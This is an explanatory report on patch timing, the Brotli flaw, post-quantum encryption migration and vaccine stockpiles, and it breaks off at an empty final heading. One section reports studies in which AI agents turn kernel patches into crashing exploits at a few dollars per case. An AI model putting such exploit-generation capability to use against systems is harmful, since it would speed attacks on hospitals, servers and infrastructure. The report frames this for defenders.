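Software flaws have become the most common way for attackers to get in. They were the starting point for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest report, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Mandiant found 32% in a different set of cases.

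### From patch to exploit with AI

Working back from a patch to the flaw it fixes used to take an expert days or weeks. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, tested how much of this work AI can do. They gave an AI agent the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws and tools for reading the code and running the unpatched version, but no internet access. For each one, the agent had to write a program that triggered the flaw and crashed the system.

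Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it succeeded on the first attempt in 56 cases. Including failures, each case took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average, or about $7 per success. Repeated attempts raised the total to 64. The success rate stayed above 50% for flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering published exploits.

A crash is only part of an exploit, and taking control of the machine is usually harder. The test also somewhat favoured the agent, because people had already shown that all 100 flaws were exploitable. But the model dates from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

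*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early study in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of public but unpatched flaws, while GPT-3.5 and open-source models exploited none. Small programs are much cheaper to attack than the Linux kernel. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average cost of about 8 cents per valid exploit, though its system searched the code for flaws instead of starting from a patch.

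Attackers still face obstacles. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that the leading models often need a lot of computing to write an exploit, and that many refuse. It also puts the number of newly reported flaws at about 248 a day. If each had a readable patch and cost $4 to analyse, an attacker could analyse them all for about $1,000 a day.

However, AI does not explain the −7 days figure. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures. Defenders can use the same methods, for example to find out which versions of a program are vulnerable and which patches are most urgent.

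### The Brotli flaw

Attackers can sometimes read a patch long before users can install it. Pu and colleagues note that Linux fixes appear first in the main version of the kernel and often take dozens of days to reach systems based on it, such as Ubuntu and Android. Some take more than six months.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Brotli, Google's method of compressing web pages. Many programs contain a copy of its code, including Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. A flaw in the decompression code let specially made input overwrite nearby memory. An attacker could use it to crash a server, read its memory or possibly take it over, but only if the server decompressed data the attacker supplied.

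Google added the fix to Brotli's public code on 27 February without releasing a new version or warning anyone (Zorz, 2026, *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*). Fixed versions of Brotli and Node.js came out on 21 October. Until then, anyone comparing versions of the code could have found the flaw, as OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) points out. Attackers therefore had a possible head start of 236 days, though the first reported attacks came only after the announcement.

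On 22 October Masas demonstrated a takeover of a server running an official version of Node.js (*Node2Shell*, 2026). A public exploit appeared within a day of the announcement, according to Sysdig's *Node2Shell (CVE-2026-111497)*. On 25 October the security company ELLIO reported in *Node2Shell (CVE-2026-111497) aka HTTP2Shell and Broccoli2Shell* (2026) that somebody was scanning the internet for vulnerable servers, and a day later it reported attacks using the public exploit.

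CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 27 October. By then, another company's sensors had recorded only one attempt to exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Adobe Commerce PolyShell Attacks Breach Hundreds of Stores* (2026). Attackers had a working exploit within days, but it was not yet clear whether they were using it widely.

Defenders had to do more than install one update. *Broccoli2Shell* (2026), a website about the flaw, warns that a running program keeps the old code until someone restarts it. Node.js versions 20, 23 and 25 will never get a fix, because their developers no longer support them. Updating the operating system's copy of Brotli does not fix the copies inside other programs, and the copy in Microsoft's .NET was still vulnerable on 24 October.

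The same was true of all five versions of Brotli offered through Bazel, a tool for building software. A fixed version arrived two days later, but projects set to use an older one will keep the flaw until somebody changes the setting. Security scanners also missed some affected Python packages at first, because the official record of the flaw listed only Google's code.

### Installing patches sooner

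Automatic updates save the most time, since nobody has to notice the patch or decide to install it. They work well for phones, browsers and home computers. They can't help with software its maker has abandoned, and they reach a copy of Brotli bundled in another program only when that program's maker updates the copy.

Updates can also spread mistakes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update contained data for recognising attacks rather than a patch, but it went to everyone at once, as an urgent patch might. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the incident as an example of why developers and system administrators need to test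 updates carefully.

A staged rollout limits this risk by sending an update to a few machines first. Suppose a vendor has a million machines to update, one update in 1,000 crashes every machine it reaches, and attackers break into one unpatched machine in 10,000 each day. Trying the update on 1% of the machines for a day would prevent 990 crashes on average but allow 99 break-ins. The trial is worthwhile unless a break-in does more than ten times as much harm as a crash. If attackers break into one machine in 1,000 each day, the wait allows 990 break-ins, and the vendor should probably update everyone immediately. How long a trial should last therefore depends on whether attackers already have an exploit.

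Organisations can also save time by prioritising patches better. Some Qualys customers act on flaws before CISA confirms that attackers are using them. In 2025 they closed 64 million instances this early, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share closed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. AI may make this worse by finding flaws faster than people can fix them.

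Hospitals and factories most need faster testing. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment automatically. One team is building a digital replica of a hospital's systems so that staff can test a patch without risking the equipment that patients depend on. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories provide similar replicas of the control systems for physical infrastructure. A replica would shorten the testing but not the wait for a convenient time to install the patch, which averages six months for a plant that can stop only for annual maintenance.

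### Depending less on patches

One alternative is to write software in which a mistake does less damage. Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. Programmers have rewritten Brotli's decompression code in several languages, which allows an unusually direct comparison. According to *Broccoli2Shell*, only the original version, written in C, let an attacker run code. The Go version contained the same logical mistake, but an attacker could only crash it. The Rust version detects the malicious data and returns an error.

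But rewriting old software takes a lot of work, and memory safety prevents only one family of flaws. On the day CISA listed the Brotli flaw, it also listed one that a memory-safe language would not have prevented. That flaw was in Adobe Commerce, which runs online shops, and attackers used it to upload a dangerous type of file and break into hundreds of shops.

Isolation protects a system by limiting who can reach it. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate network that allows only the connections the scanner needs, and a water company can keep its pump controls separate from its office computers. Kutscher recommends putting the strictest access limits on the systems that manage an organisation's other machines, and keeping backups that don't depend on the organisation's main login system.

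But the devices that separate networks also have flaws. The four flaws that attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in equipment at the edge of a network, according to Mandiant figures that Ee and Kraprayoon cite. Such equipment often lacks the monitoring software that ordinary computers have, so a break-in can go unnoticed for months.

Defenders also cannot count on having time to isolate a system once they detect an intruder. Criminals who break into a network often hand access to a second group, which may then lock the victim's files. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance.

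Automatic updates, staged rollouts and better testing reduce preparation time. Staged rollouts do so mainly by making it safe to skip longer tests. If attackers need a day to turn a patch into an exploit, an organisation that installs patches in ten days instead of 30 is exposed for nine days instead of 29. That is a large improvement, but faster patching can't prevent an attack that comes a week before the patch. Memory-safe code and isolation can prevent one if they are in place before the flaw is discovered. For a scanner or a water plant that takes months to patch, isolation should come first.

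## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

A hospital may take months to install a patch, but replacing its public-key encryption takes years because dozens of suppliers have built that encryption into browsers, door locks, scanners and the system that delivers the patches. The deadline for finishing this work may already have passed for some of the hospital's data.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

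When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers exchange some public numbers, from which each works out the same secret key. They then use that key with a fast cipher, such as AES, to encrypt everything else they send. An eavesdropper who records the whole conversation today can't read it, but years later a large quantum computer could work out the key from the public numbers and decrypt the rest. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Caballar (2026) explains in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* that ciphers like AES are much less vulnerable, so only the key exchange needs replacing.

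Copying traffic leaves few traces, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. They would presumably choose data that keeps its value, such as diplomatic messages, bank records or the design of an aircraft engine. New encryption can't protect data that attackers copied before it was installed.

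Signatures differ from encryption because a computer checks a signature at the time it relies on it. Someone who learns to forge signatures in 2036 can't change an update that a computer installed in 2030. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* points out that encryption is at risk today, while signatures only have to change before Q-Day.

Long-lived signed records and some devices are exceptions. A forger in 2036 could produce a contract that appears to date from 2026, so anyone who keeps signed records for decades should add a quantum-resistant signature to them before Q-Day. Some devices have their maker's public key permanently fixed in a chip. After Q-Day, they will accept forged updates for as long as they stay in use, so they need to use quantum-resistant signatures from the day they leave the factory.

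### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who also runs the expert surveys about Q-Day, reduced the problem to three numbers. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until Q-Day. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

If x = 10, y = 7 and z = 9, the organisation sends its last message under the old encryption in year 7, and that message must stay secret until year 17. Attackers can read it from year 9, eight years too early.

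| Message sent | Must stay secret until | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 10 | 1 |
| Year 3 | Year 13 | 4 |
| Year 7 | Year 17 | 8 |

To avoid any exposure, the organisation would have had to start the migration eight years ago and finish it a year ago. It can still replace its signatures in time, because x is roughly zero for most signatures and a seven-year migration ends two years before Q-Day.

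The cryptographer Bart Preneel rearranges the inequality to give a starting date. *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Preneel, 2026) gives the example of an organisation whose data must stay secret for ten years and whose migration takes four. If Q-Day is 14 years away, the organisation must start migrating its encryption immediately, but it could wait until 2036 to start on its signatures.

Defenders can't change z, but they can reduce the exposure by reordering the work. If the organisation in the first example moves its long-lived secrets in the first two years instead of the seventh, those secrets are exposed for at most three years instead of eight. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that NIST gives similar advice in its October 2026 transition report.

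### Choosing algorithms that might fail

NIST asked cryptographers for new algorithms in 2016. They submitted dozens of designs and spent years trying to break each other's. In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. Choosing and standardising the algorithms took eight years, and most organisations could begin installing them only after that.

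The slow process gave researchers time to find flaws in candidates such as SIKE before they became standards. SIKE used very small keys, and the idea behind it had survived about 11 years of study. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for another round. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that recovered a key from the smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. They used a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers knew. Earlier that year Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

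A hybrid limits the damage from a surprise like this because it combines the results of an old key exchange and a new one into a single key. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but always together with an elliptic-curve exchange. When SIKE failed three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still couldn't read them without a quantum computer. OpenSSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely, made a hybrid its default in April 2022, before NIST had chosen any algorithm.

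Hybrids need more computing, and somebody will eventually have to remove the older algorithm. For web connections the overhead is slight. The most common hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, adds a 32-byte elliptic-curve key to a 1,184-byte ML-KEM key. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has campaigned against a standard that would let web connections use ML-KEM alone. NIST's final report allows hybrids and, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), confirms a way for products that use them to gain federal approval.

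This insurance matters most for secrecy. If someone breaks a new signature algorithm, its users can switch to another one and stop trusting the old signatures. But switching away from a broken new key exchange doesn't stop attackers from reading every conversation they have already recorded under it.

### From a standard to a working system

Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, NIST's final report, list the layers that have to change. The work runs roughly in this order:

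1. Standards bodies rewrite the protocols, the rules that computers follow when they connect, to make room for the new algorithms.
2. Programmers add the algorithms to cryptographic libraries, the shared code that most applications rely on.
3. Manufacturers build them into chips, payment terminals and the tamper-resistant devices that hold an organisation's most important keys.
4. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' public keys, start to issue certificates with new signatures.
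5. Each organisation makes an inventory of where it uses the old algorithms and asks its suppliers when they will replace them.
6. It turns on the new algorithms, turns off the old ones, and changes any passwords and keys that the old ones may have exposed.

An organisation spends much of its preparation time waiting for others. A hospital can finish its inventory this year, but it can't convert a scanner until the manufacturer has finished its work. Government testing can add to the delay, because US agencies may use only cryptographic products that have passed an official test. A June 2026 presidential order directs NIST to speed up that testing.

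The inventory is hard to compile because suppliers seldom list the cryptography in their products. The same order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives officials until March 2027 to describe the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list that software can check automatically. NIST is also testing whether different companies' versions of the new algorithms work together, since customers' phones, for example, must be able to connect to their bank's server.

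Some old devices will never support quantum-resistant encryption. In December 2026, the NSA advised identifying in advance which equipment nobody can patch. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the agency warned that even some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

### How long earlier replacements took

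The history of SHA-1 gives a measured value for y. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Signing a file normally means signing its fingerprint, so if an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

| Date | Event | Years since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues publish a way to find matching fingerprints much faster than SHA-1's designers intended | 0 |
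| End of 2013 | NIST bans new SHA-1 signatures in federal systems, three years later than it first planned | 9 |
| January 2016 | Certificate authorities stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites | 11 |
| Early 2017 | Chrome and Firefox reject the remaining certificates; researchers produce the first two files with matching fingerprints | 12 |
| End of 2030 | NIST's date for removing SHA-1 from federal systems altogether | 26 |

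The web therefore finished switching to SHA-2 at almost the same time as the attack became practical, even though SHA-2 had been ready since 2002. Wang's team broke an older hash function, MD5, in 2004, but Microsoft was still using it in part of its licensing system years later. The spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, exploited this to pass itself off as a genuine Windows update.

Ciphers have taken just as long to replace. NIST began looking for a successor to DES in 1997 and published AES in 2001. It allowed new encryption with triple DES, a stopgap that applied DES three times, until the end of 2023.

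If replacing today's encryption takes 12 years from the standards of August 2024, as long as it took to replace SHA-1, it will be finished in 2036. But most of the 12 years for SHA-1 were spent waiting. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would reject SHA-1 certificates from 2017, and Google published a timetable for Chrome the following year. The web moved in about three years once the companies that controlled the browsers had set a date. That is encouraging, though the move to SHA-2 was easier, since the fingerprints in its usual version are only 12 bytes longer than SHA-1's.

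### Who has moved quickly

Post-quantum key exchange has spread quickly on the web. Most figures on its adoption come from Cloudflare. At the start of 2025, 29% of human traffic through Cloudflare's network used it, according to InfoQ (2025). Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that the share passed half in the last week of October. By September 2026, it was about 70% of traffic from browsers.

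The share of all requests is lower because it includes requests from bots. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives 57% for that quarter, up from 32% a year earlier. Bots made about 35% of the requests. If the rest came from browsers, roughly a third of bot requests used the new exchange.

A visit to a website behind Cloudflare often involves one connection from the visitor to Cloudflare and another from Cloudflare to the origin server, where the website's owner keeps the content. In September, only about 15% of its customers' origin servers supported the new exchange. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns against subtracting this 15% from the 70%. The 70% is a share of requests, so busy websites weigh more, while the 15% is a share of servers, each counted equally. If the busiest servers upgraded first, far more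 than 15% of visits could be protected on both connections.

The two figures suggest that encryption changes fastest where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare turned the new exchange on by default in October 2022, and most of the growth since then came from browser updates, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. A few companies make nearly all browsers and update them automatically, so hundreds of millions of people changed their encryption without noticing. Updated browsers could still connect to older machines, because two computers use the new exchange only if both support it. Messaging companies could also move quickly because they control the software at both ends. Signal introduced a post-quantum key exchange in 2023, and Apple's iMessage followed in 2024.

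Origin servers belong to many thousands of separate organisations, and each must update its own software. Progress is even harder to measure outside the web, because factory networks and hospital equipment have no central intermediary that counts upgrades.

### Why signatures are behind

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, published a report in October 2026 on this transition. According to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, the report found that products with the new key exchange were already on sale but signatures lagged behind.

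The new signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. A signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, against 384 for RSA at a comparable strength and 64 for elliptic curves, according to slides by NIST's Andrew Regenscheid (2026). The five signatures and two public keys in a typical website connection total about 450 bytes with elliptic curves and 14,700 with ML-DSA. The extra size is a nuisance for browsers but a more serious problem for satellite navigation signals or for cars that send each other short safety messages.

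NIST is considering nine further signature algorithms, which may be better than the current ones, but Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* recommends using ML-DSA for now instead of waiting. Google and Cloudflare are also trying out certificates that need fewer signatures. The certificate authority signs a batch of certificates at once, and each website proves that its certificate is in the batch by supplying a short chain of fingerprints. For a batch of a million, each proof needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each.

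Signatures are also hard to replace because they depend on long-lived keys, certificate authorities and other companies' systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). New signatures give little protection while the old ones are still accepted. If a bank installs a new certificate but its customers' browsers still accept elliptic-curve certificates, an attacker could forge an old-style certificate for the bank after Q-Day, and the browsers would trust it. Browser makers can prevent this only by rejecting old certificates, which would cut off every website that hasn't switched.

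Signatures need longer preparation than encryption, even though their deadline is later. Google now prioritizes migrating the systems that check identities, and is building ML-DSA into Android 17.

### The deadlines

On 22 June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The earlier target for the whole government, set in 2022, was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). That date still applies to the remaining systems under a White House budget office memo described in an updated guide, *NIST IR 8547* (2024).

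| Who | Target |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Everything in 2027 |
| US national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Sensitive US federal systems | Keys by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Plans by 2028, the most important systems by 2031, the rest by 2035 |
| European Union | First steps by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, as many others as feasible by 2035 |

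The British dates come from guidance the National Cyber Security Centre issued in March 2025, and the European dates come from a plan EU member states agreed in June 2025. Neither document binds private companies in general.

NIST's final report, published on 27 October, supports the American dates. It deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size, which means agencies may keep using them only at their own risk. The 2024 draft applied that date only to the smaller keys. NIST writes that the deadlines "leave little margin".

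US federal deadlines also affect organisations that have never dealt with the government. The June order calls for a rule that would require contractors to comply by the end of 2030. The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026) observes that these companies sell much the same products to everyone else. A British hospital may therefore get post-quantum equipment because an American agency required it.

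Deadlines for replacing encryption tend to move earlier. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) finds this among regulators in 24 jurisdictions. Cloudflare (2026) moved its own target from 2029 to 2027 on 3 December, the day after the NSA warned about weaknesses that AI had found. Cloudflare has worked on the problem since 2017 and can probably meet the earlier date, but an organisation with no inventory of where it uses encryption can't move that quickly.

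### Whether the urgency is overstated

Some specialists think quantum computers get too much attention. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, argued in 2025 that published demonstrations of quantum factoring used numbers chosen to be easy to factor, and that organisations had more pressing security problems. Today's break-ins support his second point, since attackers get in through unpatched software and stolen passwords, and almost never by breaking the mathematics of encryption. A hospital would be making a mistake if it neglected its patches to prepare for Q-Day.

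The danger from harvested data is also limited by the time it takes to break each key. Google estimates about 20 minutes per elliptic-curve key, so one quantum computer running continuously could break about 26,000 keys a year. Because modern web connections use a new key each time, its owner would have to choose targets carefully, and few would be ordinary personal records such as old shopping orders.

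In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems, apart from national security ones, to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. A hurried change can also cause failures. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended "a measured approach" for most users even after the NSA's warning. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's call to accelerate immediately leads to a list of six steps, starting with an inventory.

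Weak demonstrations are still not a good reason to wait. Q-Day may come with little public warning, and replacing SHA-1 on the web took 12 years, even though a successor was ready from the start. The limit of 26,000 keys also gives much less protection to signatures. Even a slow quantum computer would be dangerous, because an attacker who worked out a single key that a software company uses to sign updates could take over every computer that trusts it.

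The cost depends heavily on timing. Suppose a water company is about to buy 1,000 pump controllers that should last 15 years. Controllers that can check post-quantum signatures cost £20 more each, or £20,000 in all. Replacing ordinary ones early would cost £500 each, or £500,000. The extra £20,000 is worth paying if the chance of having to replace them early is above 4%. Even the lower average estimate in Mosca's latest survey was a 28% chance of Q-Day within ten years. The same company could reasonably rely on automatic updates for its office computers.

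The critics are therefore right that most small organisations can wait for their suppliers and spend the money on patching. But anyone who holds data that must stay secret for decades, or who is buying equipment that will still be running in 2040, can't wait. The suppliers can't wait either, because everyone else's migration depends on theirs.

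## Stockpiling vaccines, drugs and protective equipment

A stockpiled vaccine protects nobody until an emergency comes, and it may expire first, whereas new encryption protects data from the day an organisation installs it. Owners pay to keep vaccines in stock because staff can hand out existing doses within days, while making new ones can take months or years.

Besides a known threat and a product that works against it, a stockpile needs proper storage, regular replacement and fast distribution.

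### What it costs to keep a dose

Suppose a dose of vaccine costs $20 and lasts five years. Keeping one dose always in stock costs $4 a year, ignoring storage. If an attack comes, having the dose ready brings a benefit worth $1,000. The dose is worth holding if

yearly chance of attack × benefit > price ÷ shelf life.

Holding the dose costs $4 a year. The expected benefit is $10 a year at a 1% chance and $3 at 0.3%, so the dose is worth holding only if the chance is above 0.4%.

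This assumes that the dose works and arrives in time. If the vaccine works in 70% of people and reaches only half of them soon enough, the expected benefit at a 1% chance falls from $10 to $3.50, and the stock is no longer worth its cost.

A longer shelf life makes a stock cheaper. Since 1986 a US programme has tested ageing medicines in federal stockpiles and extended the expiry dates of those that pass (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023, *The Strategic National Stockpile*). Each extension covers only one manufacturing lot, stored under the same conditions. If testing extended the example dose's life from five years to eight, the dose would cost $2.50 a year and be worth holding even at a 0.3% chance.

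A manufacturer can also store the government's doses and sell the oldest to ordinary customers before they expire. This works only if those customers buy enough, and the US stockpile needs more of some antibiotics than manufacturers could sell in time. The health department ended all its contracts of this kind in 2017 but signed new ones during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Countries can save more by sharing. Suppose ten countries each have a 1% chance a year of an outbreak that would take a million doses to control. If each keeps its own million, they spend $40 million a year between them. A shared stock of two million costs $8 million a year and runs short only if three or more countries have outbreaks in the same year, which happens about once in 9,000 years. But sharing saves nothing in a pandemic, when all ten need their doses at once.

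Someone also has to pay for the shared doses. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had an agreement for a million doses of mpox vaccine for countries that needed them, but in June 2025 it lacked the money for about 350,000 doses, according to *Mpox Vaccine Shortfall* (Whiteman, 2025).

### The American stockpile after 2001

Congress created what is now the Strategic National Stockpile in 1999. Most of it sits in warehouses at secret locations. Less than 5% is in ready-made packages of general supplies that should reach any part of the country within 12 hours. Victims of a nerve agent need treatment within minutes, so the stockpile keeps antidotes in more than 1,340 places nationwide.

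The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that runs the stockpile, says that intelligence agencies and disease specialists help choose the priority threats (*The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination*, 2026). The committee that recommends what to buy is supposed to review the stockpile's contents every year, but it missed the reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019.

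The stockpile grew quickly after someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people. Officials also feared a smallpox attack. The disease no longer existed in nature, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still held the virus, and few young people had been vaccinated. In November 2001 the US government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine for $428 million, or about $2.76 a dose. The stockpile now has enough smallpox vaccine for a nationwide campaign.

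Smallpox vaccine is well suited to stockpiling because the virus changes slowly, so an old vaccine should still match it, and because vaccination can help even a few days after exposure. If a dose costs $2.76, lasts ten years and would be worth $1,000 in an attack, it is worth holding even if the yearly chance of an attack is only 1 in 3,600.

For most other threats there was nothing to buy. The Congressional Research Service (2006) pointed out that companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches. In 2004 Congress approved Project BioShield, which gave them a guaranteed customer by setting aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases. It also allowed the government to buy products that regulators had not yet approved.

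Under the first contract, the company VaxGen was to receive $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years, according to the Congressional Research Service. VaxGen fell behind, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 without receiving a dose. Because payment depended mainly on delivery, the government's main loss was time.

BioShield has since added 25 products to the stockpile, including treatments for anthrax, botulism and radiation sickness. Each one has to be stored and replaced. In 2019 the health department expected to need $1.04 billion in 2022 for anthrax and smallpox alone. Congress gave the whole stockpile $845 million in 2022, although BioShield's separate $770 million could pay for some replacements. An audit by GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the stockpile held most of the recommended types of product, but often not enough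 of each.

### A flu drug of disputed value

In the 2000s many governments bought the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in case of a pandemic. Britain spent £424 million on it. A flu pandemic was likely enough, but it was unclear how much the drug would help.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, reported in 2006 that oseltamivir reduced complications such as pneumonia. That finding rested on an analysis of ten trials paid for by drug companies, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. When the reviewers tried to check it, the manufacturer, Roche, first refused to provide the data and then sent only some of the files. The reviewers warned that their earlier conclusion might be unreliable. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) describe their failure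 to get the full trial reports.

Roche eventually released the full trial reports on oseltamivir (Tamiflu), and *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the evidence again. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The review found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence on serious complications.

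Defenders of oseltamivir replied that the trials had studied the wrong patients. Most participants were healthy adults, and the trials were not designed to measure effects on hospital admissions or deaths, as *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors* points out. Hurt and Kelly (2016), in *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, argue that results from mild cases should not decide policy for severe ones. Other researchers, funded by Roche, pooled the records of about 29,000 people admitted to hospital during the 2009 pandemic and found that those who took neuraminidase inhibitors had roughly 19% lower odds of dying. But doctors had chosen whom to treat, so treated and untreated patients may have differed in other ways.

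The case for the stockpile depends almost entirely on whether the drug prevents deaths, which the trials could not measure. Suppose a course costs $20 and lasts ten years, and the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year. If the drug only shortens the illness by 17 hours, a benefit worth $50 to a patient, the expected benefit per course is $1.50 a year against a cost of $2. If it also prevents one death per 10,000 courses, and a life is valued at $10 million, the expected benefit is over $31 a year. A government could reasonably have bought the drug despite the uncertainty, but it should have asked for the trial reports first.

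### Masks that ran out

The stockpile sent out much of its protective equipment during the 2009 flu pandemic. Kuiken and Gottron report that the health department then repeatedly chose to spend its money on other products. Early in 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. At that rate, the stock would have lasted about 30 hours.

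Refilling the stockpile to its old level would probably not have prevented the shortage. Even 100 million respirators would have lasted only ten days. A stock has to last until factories can meet demand. If that took 90 days, the stock would have to hold about 860 million respirators. Replacing them every five years at $1 each would cost about $170 million a year, more than a quarter of the stockpile's regular budget for 2019. A cheaper plan would combine a smaller stock with masks that people can wash and reuse, or with factories that can increase production quickly.

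### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, then called monkeypox, is a milder relative of smallpox. The main smallpox vaccine in the stockpile contains a live virus that can harm people with weak immune systems, so the government had also paid for a safer one, Jynneos. Jynneos, which also protects against mpox, is made by the Danish company Bavarian Nordic. The United States had spent more than $2.3 billion developing and buying it, according to Public Citizen's *Mpox Vaccine Access* (2024).

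When the first American case of the outbreak was reported on 18 May 2022, the stockpile had 2,400 doses ready to use, enough for 1,200 people.

| Jynneos owned by the US government | Amount | Condition in May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In the stockpile | 2,400 vials | Ready to use |
| In Bavarian Nordic's freezers | 1.4 million vials | Bottled, but many awaiting US approval of the plant |
| Raw vaccine | Enough for 16.5 million vials | Not bottled |
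| Earlier purchases | About 28 million vials | Expired by 2017 |

The expired vials had a shelf life of three years, so keeping a stock of that size would have meant buying more than nine million a year. Officials instead paid for developing a longer-lasting, freeze-dried version, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US let 28M monkeypox vaccine doses expire*. This was sensible in principle, but they let the old stock expire before the new version was ready, and regulators did not approve it until March 2025.

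The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had planned to inspect Bavarian Nordic's bottling plant in the autumn of 2022. In early July, 786,000 doses of monkeypox vaccine were waiting there for approval, according to CIDRAP's *Monkeypox epidemic control hinging on scarce vaccines*. The FDA brought the inspection forward and approved the plant on 26 July, 69 days after the first case. By then, monkeypox cases had risen from 31 in May to more than 6,000 in July.

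Officials reacted early in some ways. Dawn O'Connell, who ran ASPR, testified in *Stopping the Spread of Monkeypox* (Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, 2024) that the agency ordered 36,000 vials from the Danish freezers when it knew of two American cases, and 300,000 more when it knew of 35. But the Washington Examiner's *How badly did Biden botch monkeypox response?*, citing the New York Times, reports that the health department was slow to ask Bavarian Nordic to bottle the raw vaccine.

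On 9 August the FDA allowed doctors to inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin, because a 2015 study had found that this produced a similar immune response. Each vial could then provide up to five doses, though some clinics got fewer. New cases peaked at about the same time. The country recorded 31,277 cases and 55 deaths, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024). Earlier vaccination would probably have prevented some of them, but without the smallpox programme there would have been no vaccine.

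The stockpile also had 1.7 million courses of TPOXX, a smallpox drug. There are no smallpox patients to test it on, so the FDA had approved it based on animal studies and safety tests in healthy volunteers. In 2024, two trials in people with mpox found that it did not heal their sores any faster than a placebo. It may still work against smallpox, but the results weaken the case for holding so much of it.

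### The stockpile in 2025 and 2026

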